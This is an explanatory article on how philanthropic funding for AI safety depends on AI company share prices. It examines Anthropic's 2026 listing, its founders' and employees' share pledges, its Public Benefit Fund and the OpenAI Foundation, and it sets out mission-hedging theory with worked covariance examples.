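# AI Safety Funding Held in AI Company Shares

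## How can money for AI safety depend on the price of AI companies?

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a public sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds at about $93.5 billion. The company's founders and many of its employees have promised part of their shares to charity, and some of that wealth may pay for AI safety work.

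AI safety is work to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether through misuse, accidents or systems acting against the wishes of the people who run them. AI companies pay for a good deal of this work. Work outside the companies depends largely on donors, including people who made their money by building AI. If a donor's wealth consists of AI company shares (ownership stakes, listed or private, in firms that build or supply advanced AI), the amount they can give rises and falls with the share price. Disappointing quarterly results or a rise in interest rates can therefore shrink the budget of a research group that has no dealings with the company.

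### What safety money pays for

From here on, "safety budget" means what funders spend in a year on reducing risks from advanced AI, excluding AI companies' own research. It pays for technical research into how to train models that behave as intended and how to detect those that do not. It also pays for evaluation, in which outside testers such as the nonprofit METR measure what new models can do, and for policy work, which includes research on possible laws and open advocacy. AI companies sometimes pay for policy work directly. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Funders also pay for training newcomers, mostly through fellowships that place them with experienced researchers for a few months.

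Nearly all of these activities are skilled work, so salaries take up much of the money. This makes sudden changes in funding disruptive. Suppose a nonprofit spends $4 million a year, of which $3 million goes to 20 employees and $1 million to rent, computing and everything else. If its income falls by 30%, it has a shortfall of $1.2 million. Even if it cut everything except salaries, it would still be $200,000 short, and in practice it would have to dismiss several people. Some of them would take jobs at AI companies, which usually pay more, and would not come back. Their projects would stop half finished. If the money returned a year later, the group would spend months recruiting new staff and then months more training them.

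Sudden increases in funding are also wasteful, though less painful than cuts. A group of 20 cannot grow to 40 in a few months unless it lowers its hiring standard or takes its best researchers away from research to supervise. A group that receives $2.8 million one year and $5.2 million the next therefore gets less done than if it had received $4 million in each, although the total is the same. Reserves help, but a small nonprofit rarely has enough to cover more than one bad year.

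### Shares, valuations and listings

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. The company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. While a company is private, its shares rarely trade, and their usual price is what investors paid in the most recent funding round. Anthropic's May 2026 round, for example, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. After an initial public offering (IPO), which lists the shares on a stock market, anyone can buy them, and the price can change every second of the trading day.

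Valuations of the same company can differ because people count shares in different ways. Canelakes put Anthropic's valuation at about $1.5 trillion at the $83 listing price. That figure is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those behind employees' stock options. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reported a lower valuation of $1.3 trillion at a higher share price, $97, most likely because it leaves out the unissued shares. Shareholders could not collect either amount in cash, since trying to sell all the shares at once would drive the price far down.

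A listing also does not turn the existing owners' shares into cash. Of the $93.5 billion that buyers paid, about $91.6 billion went to Anthropic for newly issued shares. Existing holders sold only 23.6 million shares, roughly 2% of the offering. Most other holders have to wait because of a lock-up, a period after a listing in which insiders may not sell. The banks that manage a listing ask for lock-ups because a rush of insider sales would depress the price for the new investors. According to Canelakes, the lock-up is up to 180 days for most Anthropic holders, which would end in mid-May 2027, and up to 365 days for the co-founders. Both groups could be released earlier.

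A lock-up delays donations to charities. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, noted that nonprofits are not counting on an immediate windfall, since many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. A lock-up also leaves the donor exposed to a fall in the share price in the meantime. An employee who decided on the first day of trading to give $1 million to a safety group could not sell locked-up shares at that day's price to secure the money.

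### Why a pledge of shares is not a pledge of money

When a donor pledges AI company shares to an AI safety charity, the pledge is for a number of shares. The amount of money the charity gets depends on the share price on the day it sells them.

The table below shows the value of an imaginary Anthropic employee's pledge of 10,000 shares, made at the time of the listing. It uses closing prices from Canelakes and from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), except in the last row. That row uses a price recorded during the trading day, from Yicai's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026), a Chinese market bulletin on the shares' seventh daily rise in a row.

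| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Value of 10,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 (listing price) | $83.00 | $830,000 |
| November 19 (close) | $97.17 | $971,700 |
| November 23 (close) | $87.64 | $876,400 |
| November 24 (close) | $81.91 | $819,100 |
| December 4 (during trading) | $123.93 | $1,239,300 |

Between November 24 and December 4, the pledge rose in value by about half without any action by the employee. A charity would have drawn up a very different hiring plan on the second date than on the first.

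If the employee had promised $1 million instead, the charity would have known how much to expect, and the employee would have carried the risk of a change in the share price. The employee would have needed about 12,200 shares to keep the promise at the November 24 price and about 8,070 at the December 4 price. When donors pledge shares, the recipients carry that risk.

The total depends on the share price in the same way. Canelakes used an estimate by the news site TechCrunch to value the combined charitable commitments of Anthropic and its employees at about $156 billion when the share price was roughly $95, and at about $144 billion two trading days later. Both calculations used the same number of shares. At the December 4 price, those shares would be worth a little over $200 billion, although much of this may go to causes other than AI safety.

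Even after a gift is complete, the money may still depend on the share price. Many donors give through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that a sponsoring charity administers. The donor hands over shares or cash, receives the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants from the account later. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year but sets no yearly minimum for donor-advised funds. Selling the shares on arrival gives the account a known sum, but if the sponsor keeps them, the account's value keeps rising and falling with the company's, possibly for years, before a working charity receives anything.

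### Volatility, covariance and correlation

Volatility measures how widely an asset's returns scatter around their average. Analysts usually state it as the standard deviation of returns over a year. A yearly volatility of 60% is not extraordinary for a single technology company. Under the standard textbook model of share prices, it implies roughly a one-in-six chance that the shares lose half their value within twelve months.

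Covariance describes how two quantities move together, whereas volatility describes a single asset. To calculate covariance, one takes each quantity's difference from its own average, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products over all possible outcomes. The result is positive if the quantities tend to be high at the same time and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1 the two always rise and fall in proportion, and at 0 neither tends to rise or fall with the other.

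Suppose three donors each start with $100, and the coming year can go in four equally likely ways, which would change their wealth as follows.

| Outcome | Donor A | Donor B | Donor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40% | +20% | +20% |
| 2 | +20% | +40% | −40% |
| 3 | −20% | −40% | +40% |
| 4 | −40% | −20% | −20% |

Each donor has an average return of zero and a volatility of about 32%, so individually they look equally risky. But A and B do well in the same outcomes, with a covariance of 0.08 and a correlation of 0.8. A and C have a covariance of zero because the outcomes in which their returns move together cancel out those in which they move in opposite directions.

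The difference shows up when a charity relies on two donors. A and B together have $260 in outcomes 1 and 2 and $140 in outcomes 3 and 4, so the charity faces either a glut or a shortage. A and C together have $260, $180, $220 and $140 in the four outcomes. Their lowest total is also $140, but it is half as likely, and in two of the four outcomes their total stays within $20 of the $200 they started with.

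### Correlation among donors and correlation with need

For a safety donor, the volatility of AI shares matters less than what else is happening when the shares are high or low. Two correlations matter here, one between a donor's wealth and the wealth of other donors to the same cause, and one between donors' wealth and the need for safety work. Discussions of the subject often conflate them. Both affect a donor's impact per dollar, which is the good done by one more dollar given at a certain time and in certain conditions.

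A donor tends to have less reason to hold AI company shares if other donors hold them too, because they will all have the most to give when an extra dollar does the least good. Funders with limited money generally try to fund the most promising proposals first. If other donors are rich this year, they have probably funded those proposals already, and an extra dollar goes to something weaker. If they have lost half their wealth, an extra dollar may keep a good research team together.

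The table can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose other donors hold similar shares to Donor A, so that a dollar does 0.8 units of good in outcomes 1 and 2, when money is plentiful, and 1.2 units in outcomes 3 and 4, when it is scarce. Also assume that A gives everything away at the end of the year and is too small to change these figures. On average, a donor with a steady $100 in cash would do 100 units of good, while Donor A would do 94. Both give $100 on average, but A does six units less good because the covariance between its wealth and the impact per dollar is −6.

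A donor may instead have more money when the need is greater. Suppose that other donors' wealth does not change, but that outcomes 1 and 2 are years of rapid AI progress, in which AI companies prosper and the dangers grow. Safety researchers then have more work to do, and it is more urgent. If a dollar does 1.5 units of good in those outcomes and 0.5 in the others, Donor A does 115 units of good on average, compared with 100 for the donor with cash. A has no more money on average than before, but has more of it when it is most useful. Deliberately holding assets that gain value when the problem gets worse is called mission hedging.

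This benefit depends on the premise that a dollar does more good when AI shares are high, which could be false. AI shares might rise because researchers had found a reliable way to make the systems safe, which would reduce the need for safety money. They might fall after a serious accident, just as demand for safety work jumped. If a dollar did 0.5 units of good in outcomes 1 and 2 and 1.5 units in outcomes 3 and 4, Donor A would do only 85 units of good. This uncertainty is why the case for holding the shares includes a "may". The objection from correlation among donors needs only the weaker assumption that money does less good as more of it arrives.

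A single event can cause both effects. An AI boom could make the dangers more pressing and, in the same month, double the wealth of every other donor who holds the shares. An extra dollar then does more good than before only if the need has grown faster than the money. The money is easier to observe than the need, because filings, pledges and grant records give at least a partial view of who owns what, while nobody publishes a yearly figure for how much good a dollar of safety work does.

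## Who holds the shares, and how much safety money rests on them?

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's shares than about most other AI holdings because the company had to publish details of its ownership before listing. In October 2026 Anthropic said that roughly 20% of its shares were "dedicated to the public good". Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares that announcement with Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files with US regulators before listing, and notes that Anthropic did not break down the 20%.

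The total has four parts. The co-founders have pledged most of their shares, and many employees have pledged some of theirs. Anthropic adds an equity match, a gift of its own shares in proportion to what employees pledge. It has also placed 5% of its shares in a company-owned entity, the Public Benefit Fund. Different people control each part, and in most cases they could still change their minds.

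### The co-founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, based on the S-1, that each holds between 232 million and 244 million shares. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, or 10% of the company. The pledges cover about 1.35 billion of those shares, worth $112 billion at the $83 listing price.

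The dollar value of the pledge has grown quickly, although the founders have not promised more. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion, using Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion and an outside estimate of the founders' stakes. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) estimated nearly $80 billion, using the share counts in the S-1 and the price from the company's last private funding round. At the December 4 price of $123.93, the same shares would be worth about $167 billion.

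No contract requires the founders to keep their public pledges. Canelakes reported that Anthropic called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in the S-1 and left the timing, amounts and recipients open. The founders may give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles, and they need not follow a common plan.

The record of other technology fortunes gives some reason for caution. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, founder of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little in the early years, partly because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's donors to honor their commitments eventually.

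At least one founder has started giving shares away. The S-1 lists 245 million shares under the name of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but Lichtenberg found that 4.6 million of them, about 2%, belong to donor-advised funds. Amodei still votes those shares under proxy agreements. At the listing price they were worth about $380 million, a large sum by the standards of AI safety.

Founders often delay giving away shares because they would lose the votes that come with them. Anthropic's founders have largely removed that obstacle through the Founder LLC, a company they jointly own, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. According to Sataua, a founder remains a member of the LLC as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. So they could give away 98% of their stake, more than the 80% they have pledged,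 and still help decide how the LLC votes.

The founders' 365-day lock-up is a more immediate obstacle, although some of their shares become eligible for release after about 180 days. The lock-up on the rest could end early if Anthropic publishes its third-quarter 2027 results within the 365 days. That quarter ends on September 30 and companies usually take a few weeks to report, so this would probably shorten the lock-up by weeks rather than months.

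It is unclear how much of the money would go to AI safety. Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay that also warned about AI's dangers, but he argued for giving mainly because of inequality, saying that people who become rich from AI have a responsibility to address its economic consequences. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one co-founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for American children. Some founders will probably fund safety work, since they started a company with safety as a stated purpose, though none of them has to.

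The $112 billion also leaves out Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic since its founding and is often called a co-founder. Anthropic does not list him as a co-founder in its S-1 or disclose the size of his stake. In 2019 Mann published a blog post about identifying with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and has supplied much of the money for AI safety. His giving could therefore matter to safety groups.

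### Employees' pledges and the equity match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program. Staff who joined by 2024 could pledge up to half of their equity grant, and Anthropic would add three shares for each one pledged. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter of their grant, and the company adds one share for each one pledged. Earlier employees appear to have kept the better terms. Canelakes found both matching rates in plan documents that Anthropic filed with the S-1.

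The difference is larger than it may seem. Suppose two employees each receive a grant of 100,000 shares and pledge as much as Anthropic will match.

| | Joined in 2022 | Joined in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the employee pledges | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Shares Anthropic adds | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| Total for charity | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Value at $83 a share | $16.6 million | $4.15 million |
| Shares the employee keeps | 50,000 | 75,000 |

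The first employee directs four times as much to charity as the second, and twice as many shares as they originally received.

*Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) breaks down the TechCrunch estimate, which assumed a share price of about $95. The estimate includes $23 billion in employee pledges (roughly 240 million shares) and $53 billion in matching shares (roughly 560 million). The remaining $80 billion is the Public Benefit Fund. At the listing price, the pledges would be worth about $20 billion and the matching shares about $46 billion.

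The match is 2.3 times as large as the pledges, so if the only rates are 3-to-1 and 1-to-1, about two-thirds of the pledged shares must qualify for the higher rate. Employees who joined by 2024 therefore account for most of the pledges and an even larger part of the match. Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees, but a much smaller group of early staff will probably decide where most of this money goes.

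The match is a firmer commitment than the founders' pledge because it is part of a written company plan and Anthropic already records it as a cost. That cost was $541 million in 2025, or about 4% of the company's operating expenses, according to the S-1 figures that Token Runner quotes. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the company's charitable giving as a cost to investors, and it is one, because every new share that goes to charity slightly reduces the other owners' share of the company. Anthropic has shown that it can offer new recruits less, but taking back a match from employees who have already met its conditions would be much harder.

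An employee's own pledge becomes irrevocable when the shares pass to a charity or a donor-advised fund, if not before. Anthropic works with several providers of donor-advised funds, including Daffy. Fund providers nearly always follow the employee's recommendations on grants. The money can go to research groups, hospitals or animal shelters, but not to election campaigns.

The employees' 180-day lock-up could end somewhat early, once Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. Their only chance to sell before the listing came in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares to investors. According to Transformer, buyers were reportedly struggling to find employees willing to sell, and many staff seemed to think the company was worth more than its valuation. If so, few of these donors have chosen to reduce their exposure.

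The matching shares are Class N shares, which carry no votes. This matters little to a charity that wants cash. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

Anthropic does not require employees to support AI safety, but there are reasons to expect that many will. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. This is weak evidence about a staff of thousands, but early employees with large share grants may well be more sympathetic to the movement than the average employee. Effective altruists also disagree about priorities. Many prefer to fund malaria nets or better treatment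 of farm animals, and donors who rely on the movement's advisers may split their money between these causes and AI safety.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic contributed 846,840,960 Class N shares to its Public Benefit Fund in 2026. They make up 5% of the company's fully diluted shares and were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The board may add more if the share price rises far enough.

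The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, although its name suggests a charitable foundation. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving. The fund is also free from the rules for private foundations, which would require a foundation with $70 billion to pay out roughly $3.5 billion a year. Anthropic has announced no payout timetable for the fund.

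So far, Anthropic has only moved the shares from one part of the company to another. Token Runner found that the shares do not count as outstanding in the accounts while the subsidiary holds them. Until it approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides what to distribute, and the fund may donate, transfer or sell the shares. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which excludes part of what safety donors pay for.

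Control of the fund therefore depends on who controls the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes a board of seven seats. Three are filled by the general shareholder vote, in which the founders hold their 50.1%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors, elects the other four. This gives people without shares considerable indirect influence over the fund, but the directors they elect must also weigh the interests of Anthropic's shareholders.

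Anthropic has not ruled out using the fund to pay for AI safety, but its stated plans focus on other causes. The company says it keeps safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It wants the fund to do things the company cannot easily do, such as making large donations to traditional nonprofits or distributing money directly to particular groups of people. Its main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) likewise lists nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact as the purposes. An independent safety group could qualify as a nonprofit, but it would compete for the money with almost every other good cause.

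### How the Anthropic channels add up

The four channels together hold about 3 billion shares, worth roughly $248 billion at the listing price. Since 846.8 million shares are 5% of the company, there are about 16.9 billion shares in total, and the four channels hold nearly 18% of them. This is close to Anthropic's own figure of "roughly 20%". The gap of about two percentage points would be worth more than $30 billion. It may just be rounding, or TechCrunch may have underestimated what employees have pledged.

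Zinner reported that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares and Google 13.4%. The charitable commitments are about as large as these stakes, which are the biggest held by outside investors, but thousands of people will decide how to use the commitments. The comparison is slightly inexact because Amazon's and Google's percentages are not fully diluted.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The only comparable pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company, then worth around $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has since sold new shares at higher valuations, which reduced the foundation's percentage but increased the value of its stake.

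Faisal notes that Anthropic describes its own fund as roughly analogous to the OpenAI Foundation, but legally the two are nearly opposites. The foundation is a charity that owns part of a company and appoints that company's board, while Anthropic's fund is a subsidiary whose assets Anthropic's board can direct. The foundation's shares already belong to a charity, and US law does not allow it to give them back to private owners.

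In 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to two areas, health and what it calls AI resilience, meaning protection against the harms that advanced AI could cause. It set no deadline and did not say how much would go to each. In March 2026 it said that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on the life sciences, the economic effects of AI, AI resilience and community programs. If a quarter of that went to AI resilience, the foundation would be one of the world's largest sources of AI safety money. But its definition of resilience is broad and includes work, such as preparing for pandemics, that would not appear in most counts of AI safety spending.

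### Moskovitz and Tuna, and Tallinn

Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation matter mainly for what they may give in the future. Most of the money safety groups have received so far came from donors who became rich earlier.

The most important donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They give largely through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Since 2014 it has directed more than $8 billion to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Moskovitz's fortune comes chiefly from Facebook, now Meta, which develops its own AI models, so the largest safety donor had a link to AI company shares well before Anthropic existed. A March 2026 comparison in Transformer implies that his fortune is about $10 billion. Transformer receives most of its own funding from Coefficient.

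The couple were also early investors in Anthropic. According to Pollard, they moved that stake in 2025 into a nonprofit they have not named, so as not to profit personally. Even a small stake would now be valuable, since every 0.1% of Anthropic was worth about $1.4 billion at the listing price. The charitable money will depend on the share price for as long as the nonprofit keeps the shares.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He has funded work on the risks of advanced AI for more than a decade and now gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, most of them related to AI. Tallinn has not made a public pledge of his Anthropic shares comparable to the founders' 80%, but given his record, his shares are more likely to fund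 safety work than almost any others in the company.

The ownership table in the S-1 gives little information about either donor. US rules require the table to cover directors, senior executives and anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Smaller investors can be left out even if their stakes are worth billions of dollars, which is how Mann's holding can remain private. Estimates of charitable wealth in AI shares therefore tend to miss early investors, which lowers the total, but they also tend to count pledges in full, which raises it.

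### How large is the yearly safety budget?

Nobody publishes an official total for AI safety spending. Informal tallies of grants in 2024 came to somewhat more than $100 million, with Open Philanthropy providing over half. These tallies miss private gifts and often record a three-year grant entirely in the year of the award. They also tend to leave out government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

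The number of people in the field offers a rough check. Around a thousand people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, some of them inside AI companies. At $200,000 a person each year, including computing and overheads, they would cost $200 million a year. Funding has grown since then. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action in 2026 would alone have been a large part of the 2024 total. A reasonable range for 2025 and 2026 is $200 million to $500 million a year, with $300 million as a round figure. That figure could easily be wrong by half, but the shareholdings are so much larger that the error would hardly affect the comparison.

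Coefficient Giving probably still provides around half of the budget. In an October 2025 post quoted by Transformer, it conceded that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". An estimate of $150 million a year also fits its overall spending. It has directed $8 billion since 2014, or nearly $700 million a year across all causes, and a large part of that goes to global health. In July 2026, for example, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, a charity evaluator focused on global health, to $1 billion.

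If Coefficient supplies about half of the safety budget and the Survival and Flourishing Fund a little over a tenth, about three-fifths of the budget comes mainly from two fortunes with ties to AI companies. A collapse in AI shares would not necessarily eliminate all of that money, because Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn have other assets and Coefficient also raises money from other donors. But the budget already has some exposure to AI company shares, even before the first large donations from Anthropic's listing arrive.

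Those donations could greatly increase the exposure. At the listing price, Anthropic's four channels are worth about 800 times the yearly safety budget. If the donors spent the money evenly over 20 years and it didn't grow in value, they would give away about $12 billion a year. Directing 2.4% of that to safety would double the safety budget. If the founders gave nothing and the Public Benefit Fund gave nothing to safety, the employees and their match would still provide more than $3 billion a year, and about 9% of that would double the budget.

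### How much is firm, and how much is for safety

The table below lists the holdings roughly in order of how hard they would be to withdraw. Anthropic shares are valued at the $83 listing price.

| Holding | Approximate value | Status | Who directs it | Reserved for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion (October 2025) | Given: a nonprofit owns it | The foundation's board | An unspecified part of $25 billion |
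| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | Not public | Given: a nonprofit owns it | The nonprofit | Nothing announced |
| Amodei's donor-advised funds | $0.4 billion | Given | Amodei recommends, sponsors approve | Nothing announced |
| Equity match | $46 billion | Bound by a company plan once employees meet its terms | Employees recommend | Nothing |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Pledged, and given once the shares move | Employees | Nothing |
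| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Set aside inside Anthropic | Anthropic's board | Nothing announced |
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Pledged but revocable | Each founder | Nothing announced |
| Tallinn's Anthropic stake | Not public | Hoped for | Tallinn | Nothing formal, but likely |
| Future giving from US AI companies generally | $37 billion a year | Hoped for | Thousands of people | Nothing |

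The last row comes from a May 2026 blog post that Pollard cites, written by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimates how much the valuations of the leading US AI companies could add to philanthropy each year if people gave as they intend to, so the estimate overlaps with the rows above.

The founders' pledge is the largest of Anthropic's channels and the one its donors could most easily abandon. Together with the Public Benefit Fund, it makes up almost three-quarters of the $248 billion, and the people who promised these shares still control them. The employees' pledges and the match total about $66 billion. These shares are more likely to reach charities, and probably sooner, so the $66 billion figure is more useful to a safety group planning its 2028 budget.

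None of the four channels has a portion formally reserved for AI safety. Anthropic's existing cash commitments give some idea of the company's priorities, although its employees may choose differently. Canelakes lists four: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the $40 million for Public First Action. Only the last, 9% of the $440 million total, is for AI safeguards. It pays for political advocacy, which neither the Public Benefit Fund nor a donor-advised fund could support in the same way.

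## Why might a safety donor want to own AI shares?

When the lock-ups end, Anthropic employees who want to pay for AI safety work can sell their shares and put the money into a diversified fund. Most financial advisers would recommend this, because owning mainly one company's shares adds a lot of risk without adding expected return. The best-known argument for keeping some of the shares is mission hedging, which gives donors more money when the problem they want to solve gets worse. It comes from research on charities that oppose tobacco and fossil fuels, and the same mathematics applies to AI.

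### Roth Tran's model of an endowment

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran introduced the term in an early version of *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2015). At the time, endowments usually either divested from companies they opposed, refusing to own the shares, or told their money managers to earn the best return they could regardless of what the companies did. Roth Tran suggested that an endowment might do better to own more of an objectionable company than an ordinary investor would. An economics journal later published the work as *Philanthropic Endowment Investments in Objectionable Firms* (2019).

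Roth Tran (2017) uses a single-period model in which a foundation wants to reduce a harmful activity, such as smoking, and divides its endowment among assets. A shock changes both the amount of smoking and the returns on the assets. The foundation then spends its whole endowment on reducing smoking and judges its success by how much smoking remains.

The crucial assumption is that an extra dollar is worth more to the foundation when there is more of the harmful activity. This can happen because each additional amount of the activity does more damage than the last. For example, losing the first part of a species' habitat does little harm, but losing the last part wipes the species out. It can also happen because the remedy works in proportion to the problem. Suppose $1 million of advertising persuades 1% of smokers to quit. If the number of smokers rises from 10 million to 12 million, the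 same advertising persuades 120,000 people to quit instead of 100,000, so each dollar does 20% more good.

Now suppose the foundation moves a small amount of money from asset k, an index fund, to asset j, a tobacco company. For each dollar moved, its expected utility changes by

Cov(U_A, r_j − r_k) + E[U_A] × E[r_j − r_k]

Here r_j and r_k are the returns on the two assets, E[ ] is the average over all possible outcomes, and U_A is the value to the foundation of one more dollar, which varies from outcome to outcome. The first term is positive if the tobacco company tends to beat the fund when the foundation most needs money. The second term covers the usual reason to prefer an investment, a higher expected return. If both assets have the same expected return, only the first term remains, and the foundation gains by moving some money into tobacco.

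Roth Tran then separates the part of a share's movement that follows the whole market from the part specific to the company. Ordinary investors diversify away the company-specific part, since they earn nothing for bearing it. For an anti-smoking foundation, it may be the most useful part, because smoking rates can change tobacco profits without affecting the wider economy. The market part can matter too. A charity that trains unemployed people needs the most money in recessions, when share prices are usually low, so it should prefer investments that depend little on the market.

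Roth Tran later adds some drawbacks that the basic model leaves out. The foundation's managers may dislike owning the shares, and its donors may give less. The loss of donations is often small. Roth Tran found that 64% of US private foundations took no donations in 2011, and Anthropic's founders and employees would also be giving their own money.

A more serious worry is that the investment might increase the harm. Buying shares from another investor gives the company no money, but higher demand can raise the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise capital. The evidence Roth Tran reviewed suggests that this effect is small unless the investors are very large. In a model by Heinkel and colleagues, environmentally minded investors had to account for at least 20% of the investment in a polluting company to push it to clean up. Most foundations are far below that level, but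 Anthropic's donors are much closer, since the four charitable channels hold nearly 18% of the company. They will not act as one investor, but they cannot dismiss the worry by saying that they are small.

Roth Tran's wording became more cautious over time. In the 2015 version, Roth Tran concluded that endowments "should skew investment" toward objectionable companies unless expected returns were too low. By 2017, the claim was that they "may benefit" from doing so. Roth Tran also observed that foundations did not generally follow the strategy.

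### Hillebrandt's climate example

Hillebrandt (2018), in *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*, argued that the reasoning applies to individual donors, governments and international organizations as well as foundations. Hillebrandt also extended it to careers, suggesting that someone might work at a harmful company to be in a position to oppose it later. One example was a donor worried about AI who buys shares in technology companies and gives the profits to groups working on the risks.

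The essay's main example is about climate change. A donor invests $1 million and gives away the profits. The world will warm by either 1°C or 4°C, with equal probability. Fossil fuel shares do badly if it warms by 1°C and well if it warms by 4°C, while a diversified portfolio earns 5% in both cases. The example measures good in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health.

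| | 1°C of warming | 4°C of warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from fossil fuel shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Profit from a diversified portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| QALYs per $1,000 given | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| QALYs, fossil fuel shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |
| QALYs, diversified portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The donor with fossil fuel shares has 30% less to give on average but does 11% more good. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a dollar does ten times as much good in the hotter world, a figure Hillebrandt chose as an illustration and did not estimate. With the same profits, the fossil fuel shares do more good only if a dollar does more than four times as much good in the hotter world. A donor who accepts a lower expected return therefore needs a big difference in impact per dollar.

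One of Hillebrandt's conditions is that the market must be efficient enough that someone else would have bought the shares anyway. This is plausible for shares in a large listed company, but much less so for a start-up. Seed money for a new tobacco product, for example, might create a product that would not otherwise exist. By this standard, someone who buys Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq is less likely to affect the company than Jaan Tallinn was when he led its first large funding round in 2021.

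Another of Hillebrandt's conditions is that the company should ideally cause the problem, not merely do well alongside it. Medical device makers often sell more when people are sicker, but they can also have a bad year when health is getting worse, so tobacco shares would be a better hedge for a health charity. Roth Tran was more willing to accept a device maker as a hedge for an anti-smoking foundation, since the investment could not encourage smoking. Mathematically, the company doesn't have to cause the problem, so Hillebrandt's condition is best read as practical advice for finding shares that follow the problem closely.

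### How to measure the benefit

Jonathan Harris, an economist who founded the Total Portfolio Project, a research group on investing for social good, found a way to express the benefit of mission hedging as a rate of return. In *A Framework for Investing with Altruism* (2021), he proposed adding up everything an investment does for a donor's goals, including its financial return and what he called mission-correlated premia. His paper *Investing for Impact in General Equilibrium* (2021) suggests that these premia may be the main non-standard consideration for many altruistic investors.

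Let R be the future value of each dollar the donor invests today, and let I be the impact per dollar at the time of giving. The good that each invested dollar eventually does is R × I. From the definition of covariance, the expected value of that product is

E[R × I] = E[R] × E[I] + Cov(R, I)

In words, expected impact equals expected return times expected impact per dollar, plus the covariance between them. Dividing both sides by E[I] gives

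E[R × I] / E[I] = E[R] + Cov(R, I / E[I])

The quantity I / E[I] is the relative impact per dollar, which equals 1.2 if a dollar does 20% more good than expected. The covariance at the end, stated as a yearly rate, is the mission-correlated return. It has the same units as a financial return, so a donor can add the two. If an asset has a mission-correlated return of 2% a year, a donor who cares only about the expected amount of good should accept up to 2% a year less in expected financial return to own it.

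In the climate example, the fossil fuel shares produce 1,925 QALYs from expected profit ($35,000 times 55 QALYs per $1,000) and another 1,125 from covariance. The diversified portfolio produces 2,750 QALYs from expected profit and none from covariance, because its profit is the same in both worlds.

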